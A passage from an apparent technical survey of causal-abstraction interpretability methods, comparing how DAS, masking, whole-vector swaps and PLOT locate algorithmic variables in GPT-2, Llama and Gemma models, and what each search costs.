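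The training objective may also inflate effects. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) trained a single DAS direction for the language of a city in Llama-3.2-3B, using the same kind of cross-entropy objective as HyperDAS. On all 100 test pairs, swapping that direction just before the output changed the answer's score more than copying the whole state did. Changing only the objective removed most of the excess. They recommend copying the whole state as a reference because it involves no training. An equivalent check for HyperDAS would copy the whole vector between the tokens it selects. If swapping the learned subspace changed the country more often than that, the extra successes would be hard to attribute to information that Llama stores there.

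## Several variables and several algorithms in GPT-2 small and Llama models

RAVEL changes one attribute at a time, and most of the searches described so far looked for a single variable, or for two at the same site. Many algorithms have more steps than that, and most tasks have more than one plausible algorithm. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) studied a task simple enough that they could list the plausible algorithms in advance.

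### Seven hypotheses about one sum

The experiment used GPT-2 small, fine-tuned to add three numbers from 1 to 10, X, Y and Z, until it solved the task perfectly. The 1,000 prompts have the form "4+2+8=". Each of the seven high-level models has one intermediate variable, which holds one of the numbers, the sum of two of them, or the sum of all three. The output step adds any numbers not included in that variable.

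The seven models can predict seven different answers for the same swap. With 4+2+8 as the base and 3+9+5 as the source, the predictions are:

| The variable holds | Predicted answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| X | 3 + 2 + 8 = 13 |
| Y | 4 + 9 + 8 = 21 |
| Z | 4 + 2 + 5 = 11 |
| X + Y | 12 + 8 = 20 |
| Y + Z | 4 + 14 = 18 |
| X + Z | 8 + 2 = 10 |
| X + Y + Z | 17 |

Pîslar and colleagues call the last one the trivial model because it doesn't describe how the network reaches the total. An intervention that did nothing would leave the answer at 14. For the variable X, the unchanged answer is correct only when both questions have the same X, which happens in 10% of pairs. A high IIA is therefore much harder to get by accident here than in the true/false tasks.

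They let each subspace extend across the whole prompt instead of choosing a token position. The prompt has six tokens, each represented by 768 numbers, which makes 4,608 numbers per layer (one passage in the paper counts five tokens, which would make 3,840). The BERT study couldn't do this because it needed a full rotation over a longer input, but here the prompt is short and the rotation is low-rank. A rotation with 256 directions has about 1.2 million parameters, while a full rotation of the same activations would have 21 million.

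This removes token positions from the search. Six tokens have 63 non-empty subsets, and one subspace over the whole prompt can cover any of them. But a good score shows only that the variable is somewhere in the layer, not which token carries it.

### What happens between layers 4 and 11

Pîslar and colleagues trained alignments at all 12 layers with 64, 128 and 256 directions, and the three sizes gave similar results. With 256 directions, the models for X, Y and Z all score well through layer 4, so the network still holds the three numbers separately. At layer 11, only the trivial model works, so the addition is finished.

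In between, the scores change gradually. The models for X + Y and for Z do better than the others, as we would expect if the network adds the first two numbers and then the third. GPT-2 processes tokens from left to right, so it can use X while processing Y but can't yet use Z. But every model except the trivial one fits only partially in these layers, and there is no layer at which the network has clearly finished X + Y and not yet started on Z.

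The trivial model has perfect IIA at every layer, including the early ones where the network apparently hasn't added anything. A subspace that contains X, Y and Z separately also transfers their total. The model for X + Y could likewise score well before the network computes X + Y. The better evidence for addition is that the scores for X and Y alone fall while the score for X + Y stays higher.

The order "first X + Y, then Z" also involves two variables. Pîslar and colleagues trained an alignment for each one separately, so the two subspaces might overlap. A two-source swap would check this. Taking X + Y from 3+9+5 and Z from 1+1+6 should give 18 whatever the base is. For two variables in the same layer, there are 12 × 3 × 3 = 108 combinations of layer and subspace sizes to score, and the trained subspaces are already available.

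### What another hypothesis costs

Each algorithm needs its own rotations, so with $A$ single-variable models, $L$ layers and $K$ sizes, a full sweep takes

$$A \cdot L \cdot K = 7 \cdot 12 \cdot 3 = 252$$

trainings, and every further hypothesis adds 36. The appendix counts six models rather than seven, which gives 216. It also adds 96 trainings for two of the models at smaller sizes, from 4 to 32 directions. Each training went through about a million pairs, counting repeats, or 50 times as many as Chang and colleagues used for a candidate in Gemma 2 2B.

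The number of hypotheses can grow faster than the network. With $n$ numbers, a variable could hold any of $2^n - 1$ sums. Four numbers would therefore need 15 models and 540 trainings, and ten would need 1,023 models and 36,828 trainings.

Even that list contains only sums. The network might instead add the units digits first and keep track of a carry, as in the binary addition task that Chang and colleagues used. Pîslar and colleagues note that infinitely many algorithms solve any task, since one can always add useless steps. Researchers therefore have to choose which ones to test, and a sweep can't find an algorithm that isn't on the list.

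### Using different algorithms for different inputs

An algorithm with an IIA of 70% could be mostly right or misleading. Pîslar and colleagues suggest that the same layer of a network may be at different stages of the calculation for different inputs. They therefore combine several high-level models and assign each input to one of them. For example, a combined model could add X and Y first when X is at most 3, add Y and Z first when X is from 4 to 6, and specify no order for larger values of X.

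The method starts from the alignments DAS has already learned. For each high-level model, it tests every ordered pair of the 1,000 inputs, which takes 999,000 swaps. Two inputs get a score of 1 if the swap works in both directions, 0.5 if it works in one and 0 if it works in neither. The method then ranks the inputs by their total scores and adds them to a group one by one, as long as the group's average stays above a threshold such as 0.95. It keeps the model with the largest group, removes those inputs and repeats with the rest. It assigns any leftover inputs to the trivial model.

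Pîslar and colleagues define the combined model's faithfulness as the average score, and its strength as the share of inputs that don't go to the trivial model. The 2021 study of BERT also looked for a large set of inputs on which an algorithm holds, but it required every swap in the set to work and used only one algorithm at a time.

Combining models needs no new rotations. Testing all the pairs for one model takes less computation than training one alignment, because it uses about as many pairs and no backward passes. But assigning inputs to models is another search. There are $7^{1000}$, or about $10^{845}$, ways to assign 1,000 inputs to seven models. The greedy procedure tries very few of them, so it may miss a better assignment. Pîslar and colleagues combined models at only one layer per task. Testing all the pairs for the six non-trivial models at every layer and size would take about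 216 million swaps.

At layer 7, combined models covered more inputs than single ones when the threshold was 0.9 or higher, and using all the models together covered the most. The difference disappeared at a threshold of 0.8. Part of this result follows from the method, because the first group is already the largest that any single model can get and later groups only add to it, so the size of the gain matters more than its existence. The score also leaves out swaps between inputs in different groups, so if two models each cover half of the inputs, half of the pairs don't count. The method produces a list of inputs rather than a rule such as "X is at most 3", so someone still has to work out what the inputs in a group have in common.

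#### A logic task where doing nothing scores well

Pîslar and colleagues repeated the analysis on a logic task. Each prompt combines two true/false values, X and Y, with "and" or "or". It may also negate X, Y or the whole expression, so there are 64 possible inputs. They wrote 13 single-variable models. Some evaluate the expression from the inside out, and others first move the outer negation inward, using the rule that "not (A and B)" equals "(not A) or (not B)". Testing all 13 models at 12 layers takes 156 training runs for each subspace size.

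At layer 10, no single model covered more than 50% of the inputs with perfect faithfulness. A combination of two models, one for X and one for X after its optional negation, covered 75%.

An intervention that did nothing could reach the same numbers, though. X is true in 32 of the 64 inputs. Swapping X between any two of those changes nothing, so doing nothing is always correct for them, and the first model covers half of the inputs. Among the other 32, X after its optional negation is true in 16, and the second model can cover those in the same way. Together, the two models cover 48 of the 64 inputs, or 75%. These two figures don't show that the subspaces carry the variables at layer 10.

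Another combination covered 88%, which is more than doing nothing could achieve with its two variables, so that result is better evidence. At a threshold of 0.8, every model covered all the inputs, but doing nothing has an IIA of about 75% for most of these variables. The addition task has less of this problem. For example, with the model for X, doing nothing is always correct only within a group of inputs that share the same X, and such a group makes up 10% of the inputs.

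### Three variables in calendar questions

The calendar study by Feucht and colleagues covered three variables in each of its four tasks. In a question about months, these are the month named in the question, the offset and the resulting month. Like the named month, the offset is at the last token just before the feed-forward block of layer 18, and the result is there just after the block. The table gives IIA on test pairs for the best subspace:

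| Task | Input, before the block | Offset, before the block | Result, after the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

For plain addition, the two inputs are much harder to separate at this point, although the result is just as clear. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model may already have partly merged the two numbers. That resembles the gradual change in GPT-2 and means that a boundary between steps that is sharp in one task may be blurred in a closely related one.

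Each variable was trained and scored separately. Three variables at 64 sites require 1,536 rotations with eight sizes and 3,072 with sixteen. The four tasks together require 9,216. A joint search for just the month and the offset would have 512 × 512 = 262,144 combinations.

#### How they narrowed the grid

Feucht and colleagues chose the last token by swapping whole vectors, which requires no training. For weekdays, swapping the whole vector at the last token in layer 15 transferred the offset alone 81% of the time. The same method couldn't isolate the named day at that token, because the offset arrives there first and any vector that contains the day also contains the offset. DAS could separate the two. From whole-vector swaps alone, they might have concluded that the last token never holds the day as a separate variable.

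To choose the training settings, they tried 18 combinations of learning rate, batch size and number of epochs, but only for the named weekday, with eight directions, just before the feed-forward block in layer 18. They used the best combination everywhere else, because tuning each rotation separately would have taken about 166,000 training runs. These settings may suit layer 18 better than other layers, so some of the lower scores elsewhere could come from poor training.

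#### Deciding between two algorithms without a new sweep

Llama represents months in a circle, so it might find "six months after August" by moving six steps around the circle. Or it might add 6 to August's number, 8, to get 14, and convert that to February. Both procedures give the same month, so swapping activations between two calendar questions can't easily distinguish them.

Feucht and colleagues therefore swapped activations from calendar questions into plain addition prompts. The model output the full sum, such as 14 rather than 2, more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. This should not happen if the model only tracked positions on a circle of 12, where 14 and 2 are the same. Swaps in the opposite direction worked at least 40% of the time in all three calendar tasks. For example, swapping activations from "6+8=" into a question about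 months should give February.

The evidence is weaker for weekdays. The results fit only if Monday counts as 5 rather than 1, and Feucht and colleagues adopted that numbering after seeing the pattern. They acknowledge they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

These tests used subspaces from the original sweep, so they required no new rotations, whereas in GPT-2 each new algorithm required another 36 training runs. This saving depended on having a separate task, plain addition, for which the two algorithms predict different outputs. Many tasks have no such counterpart.

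### Tracking beliefs in an 80-layer model

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) tested an algorithm with many more variables. It mainly studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, on short stories about two characters. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model must then say what one character believes a container holds.

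According to their high-level model, the network labels each character, object and drink as first or second. It stores the labels for Bob and the bottle with the beer's own label at the token "beer". When a question mentions Bob and the bottle, the network finds the drink whose stored labels match and retrieves that drink's own label, "first". It then uses this label to retrieve the word "beer". Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback. The label the network searches with is the pointer, the matching label at the earlier token is the address, and what it retrieves is the payload.

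They first traced the flow of information by swapping whole vectors, token by token and layer by layer. This showed roughly where information about the characters, objects and drinks travels, but not what form it takes. They then wrote the high-level model and tested it at the tokens where it predicts a variable:

| Information | Tokens | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the characters and objects | Their names in the story | 20–34 |
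| Labels linking character, object and drink | The two drinks | 33–38 |
| Whether the answer is the first or second drink | Final token | 34–52 |
| The answer itself | Final token | After 56 |
| Who can see whom, if the story says so | The sentences about visibility | 10–23 |
| What the observing character learns | Question and answer | After 31 |

The first two rows cover ten values in the high-level model, with four labels at the names and three at each drink. Experiments in the appendix also locate the character and object labels at the question's tokens.

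#### Two variables from one set of swaps

Prakash and colleagues used one test to distinguish a label for the answer from the answer itself. The correct answer in the base story is "coffee", the second drink. The source story has different drinks, and its answer is "tea", the first drink. They replaced the vector at the final token of the base story with the one from the source story. If the source vector contains the word itself, the answer should become "tea". If it contains only the label "first", the answer should become "beer", the first drink in the base story. The model's output was "beer" when they replaced the vector at layers 34 to 52, and "tea" when they replaced it after layer 56.

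Because these swaps replace the whole vector, the same outputs can be compared with both predictions. Testing another hypothesis at the same tokens takes almost no extra computation, as long as the existing pairs of stories can distinguish it from the others.

#### Swapping several variables together

Several experiments change more than one variable at once. To test the labels at the drinks, Prakash and colleagues used a source story with the same two sentences in reverse order. They replaced the vectors at both drinks, so each drink kept its name but received the other's labels. This one intervention changes six values in the high-level model. As predicted, the answer switched to the other drink, most reliably in layers 33 to 38.

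Another test replaced the vectors at the characters' and objects' names. If the labels at the drinks come from those names, this should change both those labels and the ones in the question. The labels would still match, so the answer should stay the same. But if the vectors at the drinks are held at their base values, the question's labels should now match the wrong drink. The model's answers followed both predictions. Replacing only the vectors at the names would have shown no effect and could have missed the variable.

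The stories about visibility show the same problem more clearly. A sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions" should change the answer about Bob's belief from "unknown" to a drink. Replacing the vectors in the visibility sentences works until layer 23, and replacing those in the question and answer works only after layer 31. Replacing both sets of vectors together works from layer 10 onward. A search that tried one set at a time would have found nothing in layers 24 to 31.

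Prakash and colleagues interpret the gap as a mismatch between a new address and an old pointer, or the reverse. The joint swap shows that the necessary information lies in the two groups together. But it replaces whole vectors at many tokens, so it can't show that the information takes the form of an address and a pointer. Prakash and colleagues also couldn't determine exactly what the network retrieves in this step, because stories with two characters don't distinguish the possibilities.

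These tests go further than searching for one variable at a time, but each intervention takes all its new values from a single source story. A more demanding test would take the character's label from one story and the object's label from another. That would show whether the network can combine them independently, as it should under the high-level model.

#### How they kept the search small

The prompts have roughly 200 tokens including the instructions, so there are about 16,000 sites across 80 layers and about 128 million pairs of sites. Prakash and colleagues avoided searching all these pairs by using the hypothesis to choose the tokens and making each joint swap at a single layer. Each sweep then tests only 80 layers, which takes 6,400 swaps for 80 pairs of stories. However, the tests would miss a route through tokens that the high-level model doesn't include.

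To find subspaces, they used a method that takes less compute than DAS. They collected activations from 500 examples and computed their singular vectors, which are fixed, perpendicular directions that describe how the activations vary. They then trained a mask to select which of these directions to swap, with a penalty for each direction included. Training therefore determines the size of the subspace and, unlike in Boundless DAS, favors a small one.

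Training one mask took a single pass through 80 examples in batches of four, or 20 steps. Training one at each of the 80 layers would take 1,600 steps per experiment, fewer than the 1,792 that Feucht and colleagues used for a single rotation, although each step takes longer in a larger model. The mask can only choose among the singular vectors. If a variable's direction doesn't line up with any one of them, the mask has to include several to capture it, along with any other information they carry, whereas DAS could learn the direction directly.

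## Choosing the layer before training the subspace in Gemma 2 2B

Prakash and colleagues used whole-vector swaps to find which layers to examine more closely. Chang and colleagues automated this approach in PLOT (Progressive Localization via Optimal Transport). PLOT chooses a layer for each variable using forward passes alone, and the researcher then trains rotations only in that layer. Chang and colleagues also ran the sweep over every layer, so we can compare measured times instead of estimates.

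### A multiple-choice task with two variables

Their largest test uses a task from *MIB*, a benchmark by Aaron Mueller and colleagues. Each prompt states the color of something, asks what color it is, and lists four colors, each labeled with a letter. The prompt contains the answer, so the model only has to find the matching option and give its letter.

The high-level model has two variables. The answer pointer is the position of the correct option in the list, from 1 to 4. The answer token is the letter at that position. The algorithm finds the pointer and then looks up the letter, but it doesn't specify how to find the right position.

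Suppose the base prompt says that a banana is yellow and lists A. red, B. blue, C. yellow and D. green, so the answer is C. The source prompts change the order of the colors, the letters, or both:

| Options in the source | Source answer | Prediction if the pointer changes | Prediction if the token changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. green, B. yellow, C. red, D. blue | B | B | B |
| H. red, T. blue, P. yellow, X. green | P | C | P |
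| H. green, T. yellow, P. red, X. blue | T | B | T |

The last source is the most informative. An answer of B means the swap transferred the position, T means it transferred the letter, and C means it did nothing. The first source can't distinguish the two variables because transferring either one would produce B.

### How the benchmark's own baselines search

Mueller and colleagues tried each method they compared at every layer and at two hand-picked token positions: the last token of the prompt and the letter of the correct option. That letter is in a different place in each prompt, so a short program has to locate it. With 26 layers, two positions and two variables, one method needs 104 training runs for a single subspace size.

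Besides DAS, they tested masking, the method from the belief-tracking study that selects features from a fixed set. The features can be neurons or principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. They can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a very long list. The table gives IIA in percent for Gemma 2 2B, taking the better of the two positions at each layer:

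| Method | Token, best layer | Token, mean of layers | Pointer, best layer | Pointer, mean of layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 97 | 95 | 93 | 77 |
| Masking over neurons | 99 | 84 | 84 | 63 |
| Masking over principal components | 96 | 57 | 81 | 52 |
| Masking over autoencoder features | 90 | 73 | 65 | 51 |
| Whole vector, no training | 100 | 61 | 77 | 44 |

At the best layer, swapping the whole vector always works for the answer token, so it doesn't need a learned subspace. Learning a subspace matters more for the pointer, where DAS scores 16 points higher than swapping the whole vector. The choice of layer matters just as much, since DAS's pointer score is 16 points lower on average across layers than at its best layer. Principal components did badly on average, probably because they were computed from only about 100 training examples, as Mueller and colleagues suggest.

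The benchmark applies the same high-level model to grade-school science questions, where the language model has to recall the answer instead of copying it. DAS still reaches 88% for the pointer at the best layer of Gemma 2 2B.

None of these scores reflect how long the search took. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark, in which entrants upload a location and the function that converts its activations into features. They do all their searching beforehand, so a method that tries every layer can get the same score as one that tries only the right layer.

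### From output changes to a chosen layer

PLOT assumes that if a layer holds a variable, changing the layer should affect the network's answers in the same way that changing the variable affects the algorithm's answers. It compares these effects for all variables and layers at once.

#### Recording the effects

For each base-source pair, PLOT records how the predicted answer changes when the algorithm's pointer takes its source value. In the banana example with the last source, the answer changes from C to B, so the record is −1 for C, +1 for B and 0 for the other 24 letters. PLOT makes a similar record for the answer token.

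It then swaps the whole vector at the last token, one layer at a time, and records how much the network's score for each of the 26 letters rises or falls. Chang and colleagues average the records separately for the three kinds of source, adjust each average to have a mean of zero and a length of one, and join the three into a list of 78 numbers, which they call an effect signature. Each variable and each layer has its own effect signature.

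Testing 200 pairs at each of the model's 26 layers required 5,200 swaps, which take less computation than training a single rotation for the full 100 epochs.

#### Matching variables to layers

Optimal transport then matches the algorithm's two signatures with the network's 26. It finds the way to move material from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost, such as sand from piles into holes. Here, each variable is a pile with half of the sand, and each layer is a hole. The cost of moving sand from a variable to a layer increases with the difference between their signatures. The plan with the lowest total cost is a 2 × 26 table showing how much sand goes from each variable to each layer.

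In ordinary or balanced transport, every hole must receive a fixed amount, which is 1/26 of the sand for each layer. But most layers may have nothing to do with either variable. Unbalanced transport allows some holes to stay almost empty and others to take more than their share, with a penalty for the unevenness. Writing $u_i$ for the signature of variable $i$, $v_j$ for that of layer $j$ and $\Pi_{ij}$ for the amount that moves between them, PLOT minimizes

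$$\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}\,\lVert u_i-v_j\rVert^2+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}(\Pi\,\Vert\,\mu\otimes\nu)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\Pi_{\text{layers}}\,\Vert\,\nu).$$

KL measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. In the middle term, $\mu\otimes\nu$ is the plan that spreads each variable's sand evenly over the layers. A larger $\varepsilon$ pulls the solution toward that plan, which makes it smoother and quicker to compute. In the last term, $\Pi_{\text{layers}}$ is the total each layer receives, and $\nu$ gives every layer an equal share. A very large $\beta$ turns the problem back into balanced transport.

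#### Calibrating and refining

PLOT takes the six layers that receive the most from a variable, swaps the whole vector at each one on a separate set of pairs, and keeps the layer with the highest IIA. When DAS follows, PLOT repeats this for 16 combinations of $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$ and keeps the pair of layers with the best average score.

In PLOT-guided DAS, the researcher then trains rotations only at the chosen layers. Chang and colleagues tried ten subspace sizes, from 16 to 1,152 directions (half the width of the representation), for each of two variables, so they trained 20 rotations.

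PLOT can also continue without training any rotations. It divides the chosen layer into blocks of neurons or bands of principal components, computes a signature for each block and runs the matching again. It keeps the few blocks that receive the most and swaps them together. If $a_b$ and $a_s$ are the base and source activations, the new activations are

$$a=a_b+\lambda\sum_j w_j\,W_jW_j^\top(a_s-a_b).$$

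The columns of $W_j$ are the directions in block $j$, and the weights $w_j$ sum to 1. The number $\lambda$ controls the strength of the swap. With one block and $\lambda=1$, the swap is an ordinary interchange intervention. PLOT chooses $\lambda$ and the number of blocks by trying many combinations on the calibration pairs.

### The full sweep and its shortcuts

The table compares the 520-rotation sweep with guided DAS and several versions that train no rotations. Times are for A40 GPUs, and IIA is the average over the two variables on test pairs.

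| Method | Rotations | Minutes | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sweep | 520 | 509.6 | 0.896 |
| PLOT-guided DAS | 20 | 25.3 | 0.875 |
| PLOT, layer first, then principal components | 0 | 67.5 | 0.861 |
| PLOT, layer first, then neurons | 0 | 49.1 | 0.833 |
| PLOT, principal components in all layers at once | 0 | 124.7 | 0.838 |
| PLOT, neurons in all layers at once | 0 | 112.9 | 0.596 |

Guided DAS scored two points lower on IIA than the full sweep and took about a twentieth of the time. With 200 test pairs for each variable, two points is about eight pairs. In the first version of the paper, from May 2026, Chang and colleagues ran the same comparison on faster H100 GPUs with four random seeds, and both methods scored 0.931. The guided search can match the full sweep despite testing far fewer candidates because both methods choose among candidates using a small set of calibration pairs. The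 more candidates there are, the more likely it is that the winner did best on those pairs by chance.

The versions without rotations took longer than guided DAS, even though they avoid gradient descent. In the neuron version, PLOT tries six block sizes, four transport settings, up to five blocks at a time and eight strengths. Excluding combinations wider than 1,152 neurons leaves 704 interventions to score for each variable. In the first version of the paper, the same approach tried only 96 and took 3.4 minutes, compared with 19 for guided DAS. So avoiding training saves time only if the search over settings stays small.

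#### What a whole-vector swap already achieves

The whole-vector swaps that PLOT uses to choose the layers score about as well as these methods. At the chosen layers, the swaps scored 0.74 for the pointer and 0.97 for the token, averaged over five seeds. Their overall average of 0.856 is higher than the 0.833 from selected neurons and two points below guided DAS. The swap scores may come from the calibration pairs, which would make them slightly too high, but the comparison suggests that most of the IIA comes from choosing the right layer.

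The limit of 1,152 directions also makes the token harder to transfer. The first version allowed wider subspaces, and in the run whose settings the paper lists, the full sweep picked all 2,304 directions for the token. Swapping all of them is the same as copying the whole vector, so training the rotation had added nothing. Capping the width tests the more interesting claim that the variable occupies only part of the layer, but it can lower IIA.

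DAS is more useful for the pointer. In that run, the full sweep found the pointer in 96 directions at layer 17, about 4% of the width. We learn more about how the model works from a small subspace that transfers the position without the letter than from a whole-vector swap, even if their scores are close.

### Why guided DAS saves at most a factor of 26

Guided DAS still trains every subspace size at the chosen site. All it skips are the other sites, so it can't reduce the number of rotations by more than the number of sites in the sweep. If there are $L$ sites, $m$ variables and $K$ sizes, each rotation takes time $c$, and choosing the sites takes time $s$, the full sweep takes longer by a factor of

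$$\frac{mLKc}{mKc+s}=\frac{L}{1+s/(mKc)}.$$

This is always less than $L$. The multiple-choice task comes reasonably close to its limit, and so does binary addition in the recurrent network:

| Task | Sites | Rotations, full sweep | Rotations, guided | Time, full sweep | Time, guided | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 4 time steps | 60 | 15 | 54.7 s | 15.2 s | 3.6 |
| Multiple choice | 26 layers | 520 | 20 | 509.6 min | 25.3 min | 20.1 |

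At the sweep's average of 0.98 minutes per rotation, the 20 rotations in Gemma would take about 19.6 minutes. That leaves 5.7 minutes for choosing the layers.

The formula assumes that rotations take equally long at every layer, but the ratio was only 11.4 in the first version of the paper. The whole neuron search there, including the choice of layers, took 205 seconds, so the rotations in guided DAS must have taken most of its 1,149 seconds, nearly twice what the sweep spent on an average layer. Training may stop early at layers where it makes no progress, in which case guided DAS skips the layers that are quickest to test.

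Saving more time requires testing fewer sizes. Chang and colleagues used the number of neurons in PLOT's own intervention as a hint and trained DAS only at nearby sizes. This reduced the time from 19 minutes to just under 6, about one thirty-eighth of the time for the full sweep, and IIA fell from 0.931 to 0.919. With a hint from principal components, IIA fell further, to 0.865, mostly because the hinted sizes were too small for the answer token. The best number of neurons or components may not be the best number of learned directions, so this shortcut again risks searching the wrong sizes.

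### Two smaller tests

#### Carries in binary addition

When we add 17 and 25 by hand, the ones digits make 12, so we write 2 and carry 1. In the binary task, the network adds two four-bit numbers the same way, reading one pair of bits at a time from the right. After each pair, it updates its state, a list of 16 numbers. The high-level model has a variable for each of the three carries between bit positions.

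PLOT matched the three carries to the states after the first, second and third pairs of bits. Guided DAS then needed rotations only at those states and scored as well as the full sweep. This is an easy test of the first stage, though, because a researcher could have chosen the same three states from the algorithm alone. A carry can't exist before the network has processed the bits that produce it, and the network uses it as soon as it processes the next pair.

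The test is more useful for comparing ways to search within a state. In the first version of the paper, blocks of neurons reached an IIA of 0.83, principal components 0.94, and guided DAS 0.97. The carries evidently don't align well with single neurons, but they are close to the directions in which the state varies most.

Carries have been much harder to find in language models. Mueller and colleagues looked for the carry in two-digit sums in Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The best IIA from DAS was 35% in Gemma, which they consider no better than chance, and 65% in Llama. They suggest that the models may have no such variable or may store it in a way that no linear subspace can capture. In either case, choosing the layer more efficiently doesn't help. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that in the later competition, methods with non-linear functions did substantially better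 on the benchmark's causal-variable tasks, so restricting DAS to linear subspaces does cause it to miss things.

#### Single neurons in the equality network

For the hierarchical equality task, PLOT skips both the choice of layer and the rotations, and compares the two equality variables directly with each of the network's 48 neurons. This took 3.9 seconds, compared with 184 seconds for the sweep of 96 rotations. PLOT was 47 times faster, a speedup greater than the number of layers, because it doesn't train DAS at all here. In the first version of the paper, the average accuracy was 0.991 for PLOT and 0.995 for DAS.

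That is surprising, because alignments with whole neurons never scored above 0.73 in the original equality experiment. The networks and test pairs differ between the two experiments, but the strength $\lambda$ may also explain part of the gap. In one run, PLOT's intervention for the left equality moved a single neuron by 7.4 times the difference between source and base, whereas an ordinary swap would move it by exactly that difference.

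Mueller and colleagues repeat one argument for interchange interventions, that they only set activations to values the network actually produces. A strength of 7.4 can push a neuron far outside its normal range. The neuron may carry only a small part of the variable's effect, and exaggerating its activation can make up for the parts stored elsewhere. Controlling the answer this way is weaker evidence that the variable is located in that neuron. Guided DAS avoids the problem because its final swap has normal strength.

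### When the first stage picks the wrong layer

A full sweep tests every layer, so a poor score at one does no harm. But if PLOT chooses a bad layer, all the rotations it trains there will be bad too.

#### Balanced transport and layer 6

Chang and colleagues also ran the first stage with balanced transport to test whether the unbalanced version was necessary. Balanced transport chose layer 6 for the answer pointer in all five seeds, with an accuracy of 0.000. The unbalanced version chose layer 17 three times and layer 19 twice, with accuracies from 0.685 to 0.775. Both versions chose layer 24 for the answer token.

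An accuracy of exactly zero probably means the swap did nothing. The pointer changes in every pair used to score the swap, so the right answer afterward is never the base's original answer. Layer 6 is presumably too early for information about the options to have reached the last token.

The requirement to fill every layer explains how such a layer could make the shortlist. Each variable holds half of the sand and each layer takes exactly 1/26, so a variable's sand has to fill the equivalent of 13 layers. However well the signatures match, no layer can receive more than 1/13 of a variable's sand, or about 7.7%. Several layers can therefore tie near the maximum, and irrelevant layers have to take sand from one variable or the other. The calibration step couldn't correct the mistake because it tested only the six shortlisted layers, and layer 6 had the best calibration score among them.

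#### Ranking layers without transport

The swaps that produce the effect signatures also show how often swapping at each layer gives the predicted answer. Chang and colleagues tested a simpler approach that uses this information to rank the layers by IIA, then ranks blocks of neurons the same way. This approach scored 0.853 in 23.8 minutes. Unbalanced transport scored 0.833 in 49.1 minutes with the usual signatures, and 0.862 in 40.9 minutes with signatures that record only how strongly each swap changes the output.

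The search is therefore fast because it tests whole layers before looking inside them, not because it uses transport. A researcher can test whole layers first with a simple ranking. With 26 layers and two variables, there is little need for a shortlist either, since scoring all 52 combinations on 200 pairs takes 10,400 swaps and no backward passes.

The order of the two stages matters more than the matching method. When PLOT compared small blocks from all layers at once, its score fell from 0.862 to 0.009 with the same signatures. The signatures record whether the output changes but not which letter it changes to, so a block that makes the model give a wrong letter can look like one that carries the variable. Choosing a layer first catches this error because the calibration step checks the actual answers.

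#### Whole layers move every variable at once

Even a perfect ranking of whole-layer swaps might not identify the best layer for DAS. As in the calendar study, a whole vector can carry two variables that DAS would separate, so a layer with a good subspace for the pointer could still score low on a whole-layer swap.

We can use the banana example to calculate how low a layer might score. Suppose the last token's vector at some layer contains both the pointer and the finished answer. Copying the whole vector makes the model give the source's letter. If the source changes only the order of the colors, that letter is B, as the pointer predicts. If the source also changes the letters, the model gives T, but the pointer still predicts B. When the two kinds of source are equally common, the layer scores 50%, even if a rotation there could reach 100%.

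The benchmark's results suggest that this happens in practice. Mueller and colleagues found that DAS separates the pointer from the token in many layers, while whole vectors do poorly on average because both variables align with the same activations. For the pointer, the gap between the two methods averages 33 points across layers, compared with 16 points when each method uses its best layer.

PLOT's first stage worked in Gemma because the pointer seems to reach the last token several layers before the letter does, so the ranking in those layers isn't confounded by the letter. A swap at layer 17 transfers the position, and the model then looks up the letter in the base prompt.

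In the equality network, both variables appear in the same layer. Copying that whole layer makes the network give the source's answer. For the left equality, this matches the algorithm's prediction only when the right equality has the same value in both inputs, which happens half the time if the values are independent and balanced. The same is true of the other two layers, so all three would score 50% and the ranking would be useless. PLOT avoids this problem in the equality network by comparing single neurons, but that is practical only in a very small network.

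One way to reduce the risk is to keep more than one layer for each variable. Training ten sizes at the best three layers would take 60 rotations, or about 65 minutes including the first stage, still almost eight times as fast as the full sweep. Another way is to train one rotation of moderate size at every layer, then try the other nine sizes only at the best layer for each variable. That takes 52 + 18 = 70 rotations and about 69 minutes. It ranks the layers by what DAS can find in them, so variables that share a layer no longer distort the ranking.

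### Other tokens, combined swaps and larger models

Both the full sweep and PLOT searched only the last token of the prompt. They left out the letter of the correct option, which Mueller and colleagues included, and all the tokens where the model might compare the colors. So the results locate the pointer where it affects the answer, but don't show where the model first computes it.

A coarse first stage would be even more useful if the search covered more tokens. With 20 positions and 26 layers there are 520 sites, and swapping the whole vector at each site on 200 pairs would take 104,000 swaps. Training five of the full sweep's 10,400 rotations would use about as many pairs. But testing one position at a time would miss a variable that has to change at two tokens together, as happened with the visibility sentences in the belief-tracking study.

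Chang and colleagues also scored each variable separately. Taking the two variables from different sources wouldn't add much here, because the final answer depends only on the token once both are set. A more useful test would swap the pointer at layer 17 and then reset the token's subspace at layer 24 to its base value. If the pointer affects the answer only through the token, as it does in the algorithm, the model should return to its original answer. This test needs no further training, because the search has already found both subspaces.

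The prompts are also unusually uniform. They all follow one template, and Chang and colleagues kept only pairs in which Gemma answered both questions correctly. This filter removes many of the sources that best distinguish the two variables, because in the benchmark's tests Gemma was always right with the original letters but only 70% of the time with random ones.

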